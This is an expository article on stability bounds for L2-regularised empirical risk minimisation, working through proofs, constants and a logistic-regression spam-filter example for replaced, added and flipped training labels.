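# How L2 regularisation limits the movement of a trained model when its training labels change

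## Regularised training and what it means for a model to move

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows with the squared length of the model's parameter vector, so training favours small parameters. Textbooks mostly present it as a guard against overfitting (fitting quirks of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data). L2 regularisation also limits how far the trained parameters can move when some of the training data change, such as when a few labels are corrected or corrupted. For a large class of models, including logistic regression (a standard method for sorting things into two classes), this limit has been proved with explicit constants, and a stronger penalty makes it tighter.

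Several kinds of people want such a limit. A team that paid strangers to label its data knows that some labels are wrong, and wants to know how different its model would be if they were right. A hospital that trains a model on patient records owes each patient some assurance that the published model does not reveal their record. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that removing names from such records is often not enough, because the remaining fields together can identify a person. They use differential privacy, which adds random noise in an amount that depends on how far one record can move the model. A company that receives a deletion request has to consider the distance between its model and the one it would have had without the deleted data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026), a paper on making models forget,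 works with that distance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with an attacker who tampers with the data that teach a language model which of two answers people prefer, which only requires swapping the two answers.

### Training as minimisation

Supervised learning starts from a training set of $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe an object such as an email. Each label $y_i$ is the answer the model should learn to give, such as $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for everything else. A linear model has a parameter vector $w$, also of $d$ numbers, and scores an input by the inner product $w \cdot x$. A positive score means a prediction of $+1$. A loss function $\ell$ assigns each prediction a number that is small when the prediction agrees with the label and large when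 it is badly wrong.

The obvious loss counts mistakes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a graduate textbook, explain why practitioners train on something else: minimising the error count is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general) even for linear models, and the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so methods that work by walking downhill cannot start. Logistic regression uses a smooth substitute,

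$$\ell(w; x, y) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x}\right).$$

This equals 0.69 when the score is 0, about 0.05 when the score is 3 on the correct side, and about 3.05 when it is 3 on the wrong side.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the $w$ that minimises the average loss over the training set. With an L2 penalty the objective becomes

$$F_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

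where $S$ is the training set, $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean length of $w$, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. The trained model $w_S$ is the minimiser of $F_S$. Depending on the field, people also call the penalty Tikhonov regularisation or weight decay. The latter name fits gradient descent, the method of repeated small downhill steps: with step size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies the parameters by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step.

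Authors define the regularisation strength differently, which matters when comparing results. Some write the penalty as $\lambda\|w\|^2$ without the half, which doubles the penalty for the same $\lambda$. Hardt and Recht use both forms in one book, and their closed-form solution for ridge regression (squared loss plus an L2 penalty) omits the factor of 2 that the form without the half requires. Others sum the losses instead of averaging them. With a summed loss over 10,000 examples, a strength of 10 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.001$ in the averaged form.

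### Convexity, strong convexity and the gradient bound

A function $\Phi$ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, for all $u$, $v$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Phi(\alpha u + (1-\alpha) v) \le \alpha\,\Phi(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\Phi(v).$$

For a differentiable function, this is equivalent to every tangent lying on or below the graph. A point where the gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero has a horizontal tangent, so it must be a global minimum. A convex training problem therefore has no local minima that aren't global. Hardt and Recht list rules for building convex functions from simpler ones, and these rules show that the logistic training loss is convex. The function $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ is convex in the number $z$. Replacing $z$ with the linear expression $y\,w \cdot x$ preserves convexity, and so does averaging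 over examples.

Convexity permits flat stretches, and strong convexity forbids them. A differentiable function is $\lambda$-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents by at least $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from the point of contact:

$$\Phi(u) \ge \Phi(v) + \nabla\Phi(v)\cdot(u - v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u - v\|^2.$$

The tangent at the minimiser $w^*$ is horizontal, so $\Phi(w) \ge \Phi(w^*) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2$. For $\lambda = 0.001$, this lower bound is only 0.002 above $\Phi(w^*)$ at a distance of two units from $w^*$.

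One dimension is enough to see the difference. The function $|w|$ is convex, but each of its arms is a straight line that coincides with its own tangent, so it is not strongly convex for any positive $\lambda$. The parabola $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}u^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}v^2 + \lambda v(u - v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}(u-v)^2,$$

which is the strong-convexity condition with equality. Add the two functions and the tangent inequalities add as well, so $|w| + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex. Nothing in this step depends on the particular loss or the number of dimensions. If the loss is convex, $F_S$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex whatever the data look like.

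The same fact can be stated in terms of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the objective's curvature. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* shows in one line of a proof that where the unpenalised objective already has curvature of at least $\mu$, the penalised one has at least $\mu + \lambda$.

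The gradient bound $L$ is the largest norm that the gradient of one example's loss, without the regularisation term, can take over all parameter vectors and permitted examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a convex function has gradients of norm at most $L$ exactly when it is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes its value by at most $Lr$. Where a loss has a kink, and so no gradient, the definition uses subgradients, which are the slopes of lines that touch the graph at the kink and stay on or below it elsewhere. The subgradients of $|w|$ at zero are all the numbers from $-1$ to $1$, so $|w|$ has $L = 1$.

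For logistic regression the gradient is $-y\,\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)\,x$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient is therefore shorter than the input (unless the input is zero), so inputs of norm at most 1 give $L = 1$. *Accuracy First* (2017), a paper on choosing privacy levels, uses the same constant for bounded inputs. The bound on the inputs is necessary because an input of norm 5 can produce a gradient of norm nearly 5. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) states that logistic regression needs this bound to meet the gradient limit that Chaudhuri and colleagues assume. For squared loss, the gradient $(w\cdot x - y)\,x$ grows without limit as $w$ grows, so $L$ exists only if $w$ is also bounded.

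$L$ excludes the penalty's gradient, $\lambda w$. Some treatments include the penalty in the loss and get a larger constant. Hardt and Recht do this for the hinge loss, $\max\{1 - y\,w\cdot x,\, 0\}$, and get $D + \sqrt{2\lambda}$ instead of $L = D$, where $D$ is the largest input norm.

### Why a minimum can jump

With plain ERM, a small change in one term of the objective may move the minimiser a long way along a "nearly flat valley", as Zhao (2026) describes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

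A toy problem shows this. Suppose 10,001 people each answer $+1$ or $-1$, with 5,001 answering $+1$ and 5,000 answering $-1$, and the model is a single number $w$ with loss $|w - y|$ on each answer $y$. For $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, each $+1$ answer contributes a slope of $-1$ and each $-1$ answer a slope of $+1$, so the average loss has a slope of only $-1/10{,}001$ and its minimum is at $w = 1$. If one person switches from $+1$ to $-1$, the slope becomes $+1/10{,}001$ and the minimum moves to $w = -1$, the other end of the range. Collecting more answers does not rule this out, because a majority of one is possible for any odd number of people.

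With the penalty, the slope between $-1$ and $1$ before the switch is $-1/n + \lambda w$, which reaches zero at $w = 1/(\lambda n)$. After the switch, the minimum is at $w = -1/(\lambda n)$.

| $\lambda$ | Minimum before | Minimum after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A strength of 0.0001 barely reduces the jump. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in $\lambda$ cuts the movement by a factor of ten. The jump is so large because the answers are nearly tied. If 7,000 of the 10,001 answers were $+1$, the minimum would be at exactly $w = 1$ before and after a single switch, with or without any of these penalties.

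Too much penalty causes its own problem, which Zhao describes as a bias toward the origin. With $\lambda = 2$, the slope below $w = 1$ is $-1 + 2w$, so the minimum is at $w = 0.5$ even if all 10,001 answers are $+1$.

Flat directions arise easily in models with many parameters. If a dataset contains the same feature twice, only the sum of the two matching parameters affects the predictions, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. ERM without a penalty then has infinitely many minimisers if it has any. Hardt and Recht make the same point about models with more parameters than examples, where $\lambda = 0$ leaves infinitely many solutions and any $\lambda > 0$ leaves one. With the duplicated feature, the penalty selects the equal split because that is the shortest vector with the required sum.

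### Model deviation and the ways data can change

Let $S$ be the original training set and $S'$ the changed one. The model deviation is the Euclidean distance between the two trained parameter vectors, $\|w_S - w_{S'}\|$. If the loss is convex and $\lambda$ is positive, each objective has exactly one minimiser, so the deviation is well defined. With $\lambda = 0$ there may be many minimisers, and the deviation may depend on which ones the software returns.

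The change from $S$ to $S'$ can take several forms:

- **Replacing an example.** Someone swaps $(x_i, y_i)$ for an arbitrary $(x', y')$, and $n$ stays the same. Chaudhuri and colleagues use this version. Their two datasets share $n - 1$ examples, and the remaining one holds one person's private data.
- **Adding or removing an example.** The size becomes $n + 1$ or $n - 1$, so the weight of every other example in the average shifts slightly too. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* compares a dataset with the same dataset plus $m$ further examples.
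- **Changing a label.** The pair $(x_i, y_i)$ becomes $(x_i, y_i')$ and the input stays put. With only two classes there is just one other label, so the change is a label flip.

A label change is a replacement in which the new example has the same input as the old one. Any limit that covers every replacement therefore also covers label changes, though it may be looser than necessary because other replacements can also change the input. In practice, several labels usually change at once.

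Deviation measures the distance between two models' parameters. Zhao notes that two models may be far apart in parameter space and still predict almost identically. For a linear model with bounded inputs, however, a small deviation guarantees a small change in predictions. If $\|x\| \le 1$, the score $w \cdot x$ changes by no more than the deviation. The logistic function that converts scores into probabilities has slope at most $1/4$, so a deviation of 0.4 shifts a predicted probability by at most 0.1.

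### The running example

The running example is a spam filter that uses logistic regression. It has $n = 10{,}000$ emails, $d = 50$ features per email, labels of $\pm 1$, and regularisation strength $\lambda = 0.001$. Every input has norm at most 1, so the gradient bound is $L = 1$. An engineer can ensure this by dividing all inputs by a fixed number at least as large as the largest input norm. Chaudhuri and colleagues make the same assumption about input norms.

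The value of $\lambda$ is ordinary. Hardt and Recht suggest a strength of $L/(B\sqrt{n})$ when the candidate models have norm up to $B$, which gives 0.001 for $L = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $B = 10$.

It helps to know how long the trained vector can be, because a deviation of 1 means little for a vector of length 1,000 and a great deal for a vector of length 2. The zero vector gives every email a loss of $\log 2$ and pays no penalty. The trained model minimises the objective, so it does at least as well:

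$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_S\|^2 \le F_S(w_S) \le F_S(0) = \log 2.$$

Hence $\|w_S\| \le \sqrt{2\log 2 / 0.001} \approx 37$ for any 10,000 emails and any labels. Software does not find $w_S$ exactly, but by strong convexity, a solver that stops once the gradient of $F_S$ has norm $10^{-6}$ is within $10^{-6}/\lambda = 0.001$ of the true minimiser.

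## How strong convexity bounds the movement of the trained model

If someone replaces one of the 10,000 emails in the running example and retrains the spam filter, the parameter vector moves by at most 0.2. The general statement, for any convex loss with gradient bound $L$ and any training set of $n$ examples, is

$$\|w_S - w_{S'}\| \le \frac{2L}{\lambda n}.$$

The proof needs two facts. Replacing one example changes the gradient of the objective only slightly, and a strongly convex function has a small gradient only near its minimum.

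### The gradient proof

Suppose the example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ in $S$ becomes $z'$ in $S'$. The old model $w_S$ minimises $F_S$, so $\nabla F_S(w_S) = 0$. The new objective differs from the old one in a single term of the average, and the penalty cancels because both objectives contain it:

$$\nabla F_{S'}(w_S) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\nabla \ell(w_S; z') - \nabla \ell(w_S; z_i)\Big).$$

Each gradient on the right has norm at most $L$, so their difference has norm at most $2L$, which it reaches only if the two point in opposite directions. The gradient of the new objective at the old minimum therefore has norm at most $2L/n$, which is 0.0002 in the running example.

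To turn this into a distance, write the strong-convexity inequality for a function $\Phi$ twice, once with the tangent at $v$ and once with the tangent at $u$:

$$\Phi(u) \ge \Phi(v) + \nabla\Phi(v)\cdot(u-v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u-v\|^2,$$
$$\Phi(v) \ge \Phi(u) + \nabla\Phi(u)\cdot(v-u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u-v\|^2.$$

Adding them cancels the function values and leaves

$$\big(\nabla\Phi(u) - \nabla\Phi(v)\big)\cdot(u-v) \ge \lambda\|u-v\|^2.$$

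In one dimension this means that the slope rises by at least $\lambda$ for every unit of distance. Now let $v$ be the minimiser $w^*$, where the gradient is zero. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the left side is at most $\|\nabla\Phi(u)\|\,\|u-w^*\|$. Dividing by $\lambda\|u-w^*\|$ gives

$$\|u - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla\Phi(u)\|}{\lambda}.$$

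If $\Phi$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex, a point $u$ where its gradient has norm $g$ lies within $g/\lambda$ of its minimum. Setting $\Phi = F_{S'}$ and $u = w_S$ shows that $w_S$ lies within $2L/(\lambda n)$ of the minimum of $F_{S'}$. For the spam filter, this bound is 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove their sensitivity result this way. Their lemma assumes that both objectives are strongly convex, but the proof uses this for only one of them. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, require the other objective only to be convex and have a minimum. They also evaluate the gradient difference at one specific point, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues take its maximum over all parameter vectors.

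Anyone who already has a trained model can get a tighter bound by using the gradients for the specific examples instead of the worst case. Suppose the filter classifies the old email correctly with a score of 3 and would classify its replacement correctly with a score of 2. Under logistic loss the two gradients have norms of at most 0.047 and 0.119, so the model moves by at most 0.166/(0.001 × 10,000), or about 0.017. The worst-case bound of 0.2 is about twelve times as large.

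### Several replacements

Replacing $k$ examples changes $k$ terms of the average, so the new objective's gradient at the old minimum has norm at most $2kL/n$, and the model moves by at most $2kL/(\lambda n)$. For the spam filter, this bound grows by 0.2 with each replaced email. Every trained vector for the filter has norm at most about 37.2, so no two of them are more than about 74.5 apart. Once 373 emails are replaced, which is under 4% of the data, the bound exceeds 74.5 and becomes vacuous, meaning it is true but too large to exclude anything.

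The factor $k$ allows for the possibility that all the gradient changes point the same way. When only labels change, Yaakoubi and colleagues instead bound the combined effect using the largest singular value $s$ of the matrix whose columns are the inputs, which measures how far the inputs can line up along one direction. If the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of score, their argument gives a movement of at most $2s\sqrt{k}/(\lambda n)$. For 10,000 inputs of norm 1 spread evenly over 50 dimensions, $s = \sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$. With 300 changed labels, this bound is 49, compared with 60 for the bound with the factor $k$. The bound with the factor $k$ is tighter when fewer than 200 labels change.

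### The same bound from objective values

The gradient proof assumes a differentiable loss. The hinge loss has a kink, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with smoothed versions before applying their theorem. Subgradients would extend the proof to losses with kinks, but a proof that compares objective values doesn't need differentiability.

Let $r = \|w_S - w_{S'}\|$. Each objective grows at least quadratically away from its own minimum:

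$$F_S(w_{S'}) - F_S(w_S) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}r^2, \qquad F_{S'}(w_S) - F_{S'}(w_{S'}) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}r^2.$$

These inequalities do not need a gradient either. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) derives them by comparing the minimum with a point on the segment between the two models and letting that point slide towards the minimum. Add the two inequalities. The penalty and the $n-1$ shared examples cancel, leaving

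$$\lambda r^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(w_{S'};z_i) - \ell(w_S;z_i) + \ell(w_S;z') - \ell(w_{S'};z')\Big] \le \frac{2Lr}{n}.$$

The last step holds because moving the parameters by $r$ changes any one example's loss by at most $Lr$. Dividing by $\lambda r$ gives $2L/(\lambda n)$ again. *Differentially-Private Logistic Regression for Detecting Multiple-SNP Association in GWAS Databases* (2014) contains a general form of this argument for two objectives that share a $\lambda$-strongly convex part and differ in one convex term each. If those terms are Lipschitz with constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the minimisers are at most $(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)/\lambda$ apart. Here both constants equal $L/n$.

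Many published proofs end with $4L/(\lambda n)$ instead. Livni (2021), in *Lecture 7*, a set of course notes on stochastic convex optimisation, uses the same objective as the running example and gets the larger constant. So do Hardt and Recht, Zhao and *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*. They work with $F_S$ alone and write

$$F_S(w_{S'}) - F_S(w_S) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\ldots\Big] + \Big[F_{S'}(w_{S'}) - F_{S'}(w_S)\Big],$$

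where the first bracket is the one above, at most $2Lr$. The final bracket is negative or zero because $w_{S'}$ minimises $F_{S'}$, so they drop it. That leaves $\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2 \le 2Lr/n$, hence $r \le 4L/(\lambda n)$.

The dropped bracket is at most $-\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2$ because the other objective is also strongly convex, so keeping the bracket restores the missing half. The gradient proof uses the strong convexity of only one objective, but it loses nothing because its inequality already combines tangent bounds at two points.

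Using the looser constant doubles the noise for anyone who adds noise in proportion to the bound, but the factor of two does not affect theorems about how fast errors shrink as $n$ grows.

### A loss that attains the bound

No proof from these assumptions alone can produce a constant below 2. Take the linear loss $\ell(w; x, y) = -y\,x\cdot w$ with $\|x\| = 1$. Its gradient is $-y\,x$, so $L = 1$. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

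$$w_S = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Flipping the label $y_j$ changes one term of the sum from $y_jx_j$ to $-y_jx_j$, which moves the minimum by exactly $2/(\lambda n)$. This attains the one-example bound for any label in any dataset of unit-norm inputs. If $k$ examples share the same input and label, flipping all of them moves the minimum by exactly $2k/(\lambda n)$.

This loss is closely related to the hinge loss used in practice, although it falls without limit. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studies it with an added constant, as $1 - y\,w\cdot x$, and calls it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the clamp at zero. The paper proves that the two losses have the same minimiser if every input has norm at most $R$ and $\lambda \ge R^2$, because a penalty this strong keeps every score between $-1$ and $1$, where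 the losses are equal. The weights of a support vector machine (the classifier trained on hinge loss) with unit-norm inputs and $\lambda = 1$ therefore move by exactly $2/n$ when one label flips. That $\lambda$ is a thousand times the strength in the running example.

The absolute loss in the vote of 10,001 people also reaches the bound. With $\lambda = 0.001$, its minimum moved by 0.20, from 0.10 to −0.10, and the bound $2/(0.001 \times 10{,}001)$ is also 0.20.

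The linear loss also shows that a smaller movement need not change fewer predictions. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold divides both the movement and $w_S$ by ten. van Rooyen and colleagues point out that, under this loss, $\lambda$ changes the size of the scores but never their sign. A label flip that turns one email from spam to not-spam at $\lambda = 0.001$ does the same at $\lambda = 1$, although the model moves only a thousandth as far.

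### Conventions that change the constant

The bound depends on whether the regulariser includes a factor of one half. Without it, the function $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is $2\lambda$-strongly convex, so the one-example bound becomes $L/(\lambda n)$. Applying that formula to an objective with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ gives half the true bound, and noise scaled to that value is too small for the privacy guarantee.

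If the objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, dividing it by $n$ gives the equivalent $\lambda$ without changing the minimiser. For example, logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn minimises $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ plus $C$ times the summed loss, so dividing by $Cn$ gives $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$.

| Objective | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Bound for one replacement | Setting that matches the running example |
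|---|---|---|---|
| average loss $+ \frac{a}{2}\|w\|^2$ | $a$ | $2L/(an)$ | $a = 0.001$ |
| average loss $+ a\|w\|^2$ | $2a$ | $L/(an)$ | $a = 0.0005$ |
| summed loss $+ \frac{a}{2}\|w\|^2$ | $a/n$ | $2L/a$ | $a = 10$ |
| summed loss $+ a\|w\|^2$ | $2a/n$ | $L/a$ | $a = 5$ |
| $C\,\times$ summed loss $+ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ | $1/(Cn)$ | $2LC$ | $C = 0.1$ |

The last three bounds do not contain $n$. With scikit-learn's default of $C = 1$ and inputs of norm at most 1, replacing one example can move the model by up to 2 regardless of the training set's size, because a fixed $C$ weakens the penalty relative to the average loss as the dataset grows.

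An unpenalised intercept can also break the bound. Many programs fit a score of $w\cdot x + b$ and leave $b$ out of the penalty, so the objective need not be strongly convex in $b$. Suppose 9,999 emails carry the label $+1$ and one carries $-1$. Logistic regression then has a finite best intercept. If that one label changes to $+1$, the loss keeps falling as $b$ grows, so the objective has no minimum and the movement has no finite bound. Penalising $b$ with the same $\lambda$ fixes this. It is equivalent to adding a constant feature equal to 1, so inputs of norm at most 1 then have norm at most $\sqrt{2}$, and $L$ rises from 1 to about 1.41.

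### Adding or removing an example

Suppose the dataset grows from $n$ to $n+1$ examples. At the old minimum the old loss gradients sum to $-n\lambda w_S$, so the gradient of the new objective there is

$$\frac{\nabla\ell(w_S; z_{n+1}) + \lambda w_S}{n+1}.$$

The model therefore moves by at most $(L + \lambda\|w_S\|)/(\lambda(n+1))$. The vector $\lambda w_S$ is minus the average of $n$ loss gradients, so its norm is at most $L$ and the model moves by at most $2L/(\lambda(n+1))$. The linear loss also attains this bound when the training set is $n$ copies of one unit-norm example and the added example is a copy with the opposite label. Removing one of $n$ examples reverses this step, so the bound is $2L/(\lambda n)$. Adding or removing an example can therefore move the model essentially as far as replacing one.

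For logistic regression, it takes about half. In the running example, $\lambda\|w_S\|$ is at most 0.037, so adding one email moves the filter by at most 0.104.

Sensitivity is the largest model deviation over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, but papers on differential privacy differ on which datasets are neighbours. Chaudhuri and colleagues use datasets that differ by a replacement, whereas Cho and Awan (2026), in *Beyond Data Splitting*, use datasets that differ by an addition or deletion. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so sensitivity to replacements is at most about twice the sensitivity to additions and deletions. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) proves its replacement bound this way, and the result is exactly double its removal bound.

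### Training that stops short of the minimum

Both proofs compare exact minimisers, which software only approximates. Suppose training returns a vector $\hat w$ whose objective value is within $\Delta$ of the minimum. Quadratic growth gives $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat w - w_S\|^2 \le \Delta$, so

$$\|\hat w - w_S\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\Delta}{\lambda}}.$$

The same holds for the model trained on $S'$. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) uses the triangle inequality to add the distances from one returned model to its exact minimiser, from that minimiser to the other, and from there to the other returned model. With the sharper constant, the total is at most $2L/(\lambda n) + 2\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$.

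| $\Delta$ | Added per model | Total for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0045 | 0.209 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.045 | 0.289 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.447 | 1.094 |

The correction scales with the square root of $\Delta$, so reducing $\Delta$ a hundredfold shrinks the correction only tenfold. At $\Delta = 10^{-4}$, which seems accurate for a loss that starts at 0.69, the correction is more than four times the bound itself. A training log doesn't show $\Delta$ because the exact minimum is unknown, and a solver that stops when the loss has almost stopped changing may still be some way above that minimum. The gradient norm can be measured, and dividing it by $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the distance to the minimiser.

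The number of steps training needs to get close enough depends on whether the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change abruptly. For losses with kinks, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy quote a guarantee of $\Delta \le 4L^2/(\lambda T)$ after $T$ steps of projected gradient descent with decreasing step sizes, where $L$ also accounts for the penalty. Under this guarantee, reducing the correction for one model to $2L/(\lambda n)$ takes $T = 2n^2$ steps, or 200 million passes over the 10,000 emails. For smooth losses, $\Delta$ falls exponentially with the number of steps. In the running example, the objective's gradient changes by at most 0.251 per unit of distance, so the standard rate for gradient descent brings $\Delta$ below $5\times10^{-8}$ in about 4,100 steps.

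For smooth losses the correction is sometimes unnecessary. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy note that gradient descent with a constant step size keeps the stability guarantee after any number of steps. Let the gradient of the objective change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and run gradient descent with step size $1/\beta$ on $S$ and on $S'$ from the same starting point. One step on the same objective leaves two points at most $1 - \lambda/\beta$ times as far apart as they were, and the replaced example adds at most $2L/(\beta n)$ to the distance. If $r_t$ is the distance after $t$ steps,

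$$r_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big) r_t + \frac{2L}{\beta n}.$$

If both runs start from the same point ($r_0 = 0$) and take the same steps, the distance between them never exceeds $2L/(\lambda n)$, even if training stops early. The correction in the table is for cases where we know only how close the solver came to the minimum.

### What happens as λ goes to zero

The bound grows like $1/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ shrinks, and gives no limit at $\lambda = 0$. Whether the actual movement also grows depends on the loss and the data. In the vote of 10,001 people, the movement grows no larger than 2, the distance between the two possible answers. Under the linear loss, the minimiser is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the movement grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0. With no penalty, the linear loss generally has no minimum.

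Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026), in *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability*, give an example with a smooth loss. A model with one parameter $w$ has the objective $\frac{1}{2}(\varepsilon w - 1)^2$, which is the squared loss for a single input $\varepsilon$ with label 1. Its minimum is at $w = 1/\varepsilon$, and changing the label to $-1$ moves it to $-1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is a movement of 200. With the L2 penalty, the minimum for label 1 is at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon^2 + \lambda)$, and the same label change moves it by 18 at $\lambda = 0.001$ and by 182 at $\lambda = 0.00001$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the movement levels off at 200 because the loss itself has curvature $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would give a larger movement, so without the penalty no single limit holds for all datasets.

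Bounja and colleagues warn against treating stability at a fixed $\lambda > 0$ as evidence about the unpenalised problem. A regularised model may barely move even when the set of unpenalised minimisers is unstable.

In practice $\lambda$ usually falls as the dataset grows, and the bound shrinks only if $\lambda n$ increases. Hardt and Recht suggest $\lambda = L/(B\sqrt{n})$, which gives a bound of $2B/\sqrt{n}$. For $B = 10$, the bound is 0.2 at 10,000 examples and 0.02 at a million. If $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$, as it is under a fixed $C$, the bound stays constant, and if $\lambda$ falls faster than $1/n$, the bound grows.

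*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that a trained model can perform poorly on new data when strong convexity is very small. For $n$ examples and $6n$ parameters, it constructs losses with gradients of norm at most 7 and strong convexity of only $7/n^{1.5}$. With probability at least one half, every vector that comes close enough to minimising the training loss has a higher expected loss on new data than the zero vector, by a margin that does not shrink as $n$ grows. For these constants the movement bound is $2\sqrt{n}$, or 200 at 10,000 examples.

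## What a changed label does to the objective

The bound $2L/(\lambda n)$ holds even if the new example has nothing in common with the old one. Relabelling an email leaves its input unchanged, which limits how much its loss gradient can change. For the spam filter, this lowers the bound on the model's movement from 0.2 to 0.1.

The usual losses for linear models depend on $w$ only through the score $s = w\cdot x$. Write $\phi_y(s)$ for the loss at score $s$ when the label is $y$. By the chain rule the gradient is $\phi_y'(s)\,x$, a slope times the input, so changing the label from $y$ to $y'$ changes the gradient by

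$$\big(\phi_{y'}'(s) - \phi_y'(s)\big)\,x.$$

This vector lies along $x$, and its length is $\|x\|$ times the gap between the two slopes. By the gradient proof, the trained model moves at most that length divided by $\lambda n$.

### Logistic loss

Let $p = \sigma(s)$ be the probability of spam that the filter assigns to an email. The slope of the logistic loss in $s$ is $-(1-p)$ if the label is spam and $p$ if it is not. For example, an email with $p = 0.9$ has slopes of $-0.1$ and $0.9$. The two slopes always differ by 1, so flipping the label changes the gradient of that email's loss by a vector of norm $\|x\|$, whatever the current model. The model therefore moves by at most $\|x\|/(\lambda n)$, which is 0.1 for an input of norm 1.

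Replacing one email with another changes the gradient by nearly $2L$ only if the filter is badly wrong about both emails and their gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose $w$ has length 10 and points along the first feature. Two spam emails have first feature $-0.3$ and second features $0.954$ and $-0.954$. Both score $-3$, so the filter confidently misclassifies them, and replacing one with the other changes the gradient by 1.82. Flipping an email's label cannot change the gradient this much, because the filter cannot be confidently wrong about the same email under both labels.

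This comparison concerns the worst case, and in ordinary cases a flip can change the gradient more than a replacement does. In the earlier example of two correctly classified emails, with scores of 3 and 2, the replacement changes the gradient by at most 0.17, while flipping either email's label changes it by the full $\|x\|$.

### A flip adds a linear term

The constant gap between the slopes comes from an identity. Since $1 + e^{s} = e^{s}(1 + e^{-s})$,

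$$\log(1+e^{s}) = \log(1+e^{-s}) + s.$$

Flipping the label $y_i$ therefore adds $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ to that example's loss, and the new objective is

$$F_{S'}(w) = F_S(w) + \frac{y_i}{n}\,w\cdot x_i.$$

Flipping the label adds a linear function of $w$ to the objective, which changes the gradient by a constant and leaves the Hessian unchanged at every $w$. (Objective perturbation, a privacy method, adds a random linear function.) The Hessian at the new minimum can still differ from the Hessian at the old one, because the Hessian depends on $w$ and the minimum has moved.

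Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues identify the losses with this property in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016). They call a loss $\ell(z)$ of the margin $z = y\,w\cdot x$ linear-odd if $\ell(z) - \ell(-z)$ is linear in $z$. Logistic loss and squared loss qualify, as does the linear loss that attains the replacement bound. The perceptron loss $\max\{0, -z\}$ also qualifies, despite its kink at zero, because flipping a label adds exactly $z$ to it. The hinge loss does not qualify.

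For any linear-odd loss, the labels enter the objective only through a single vector. For logistic loss, averaging the identity over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i}\right) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot x_i}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{w\cdot x_i}\right)\Big] - \frac12\,w\cdot\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

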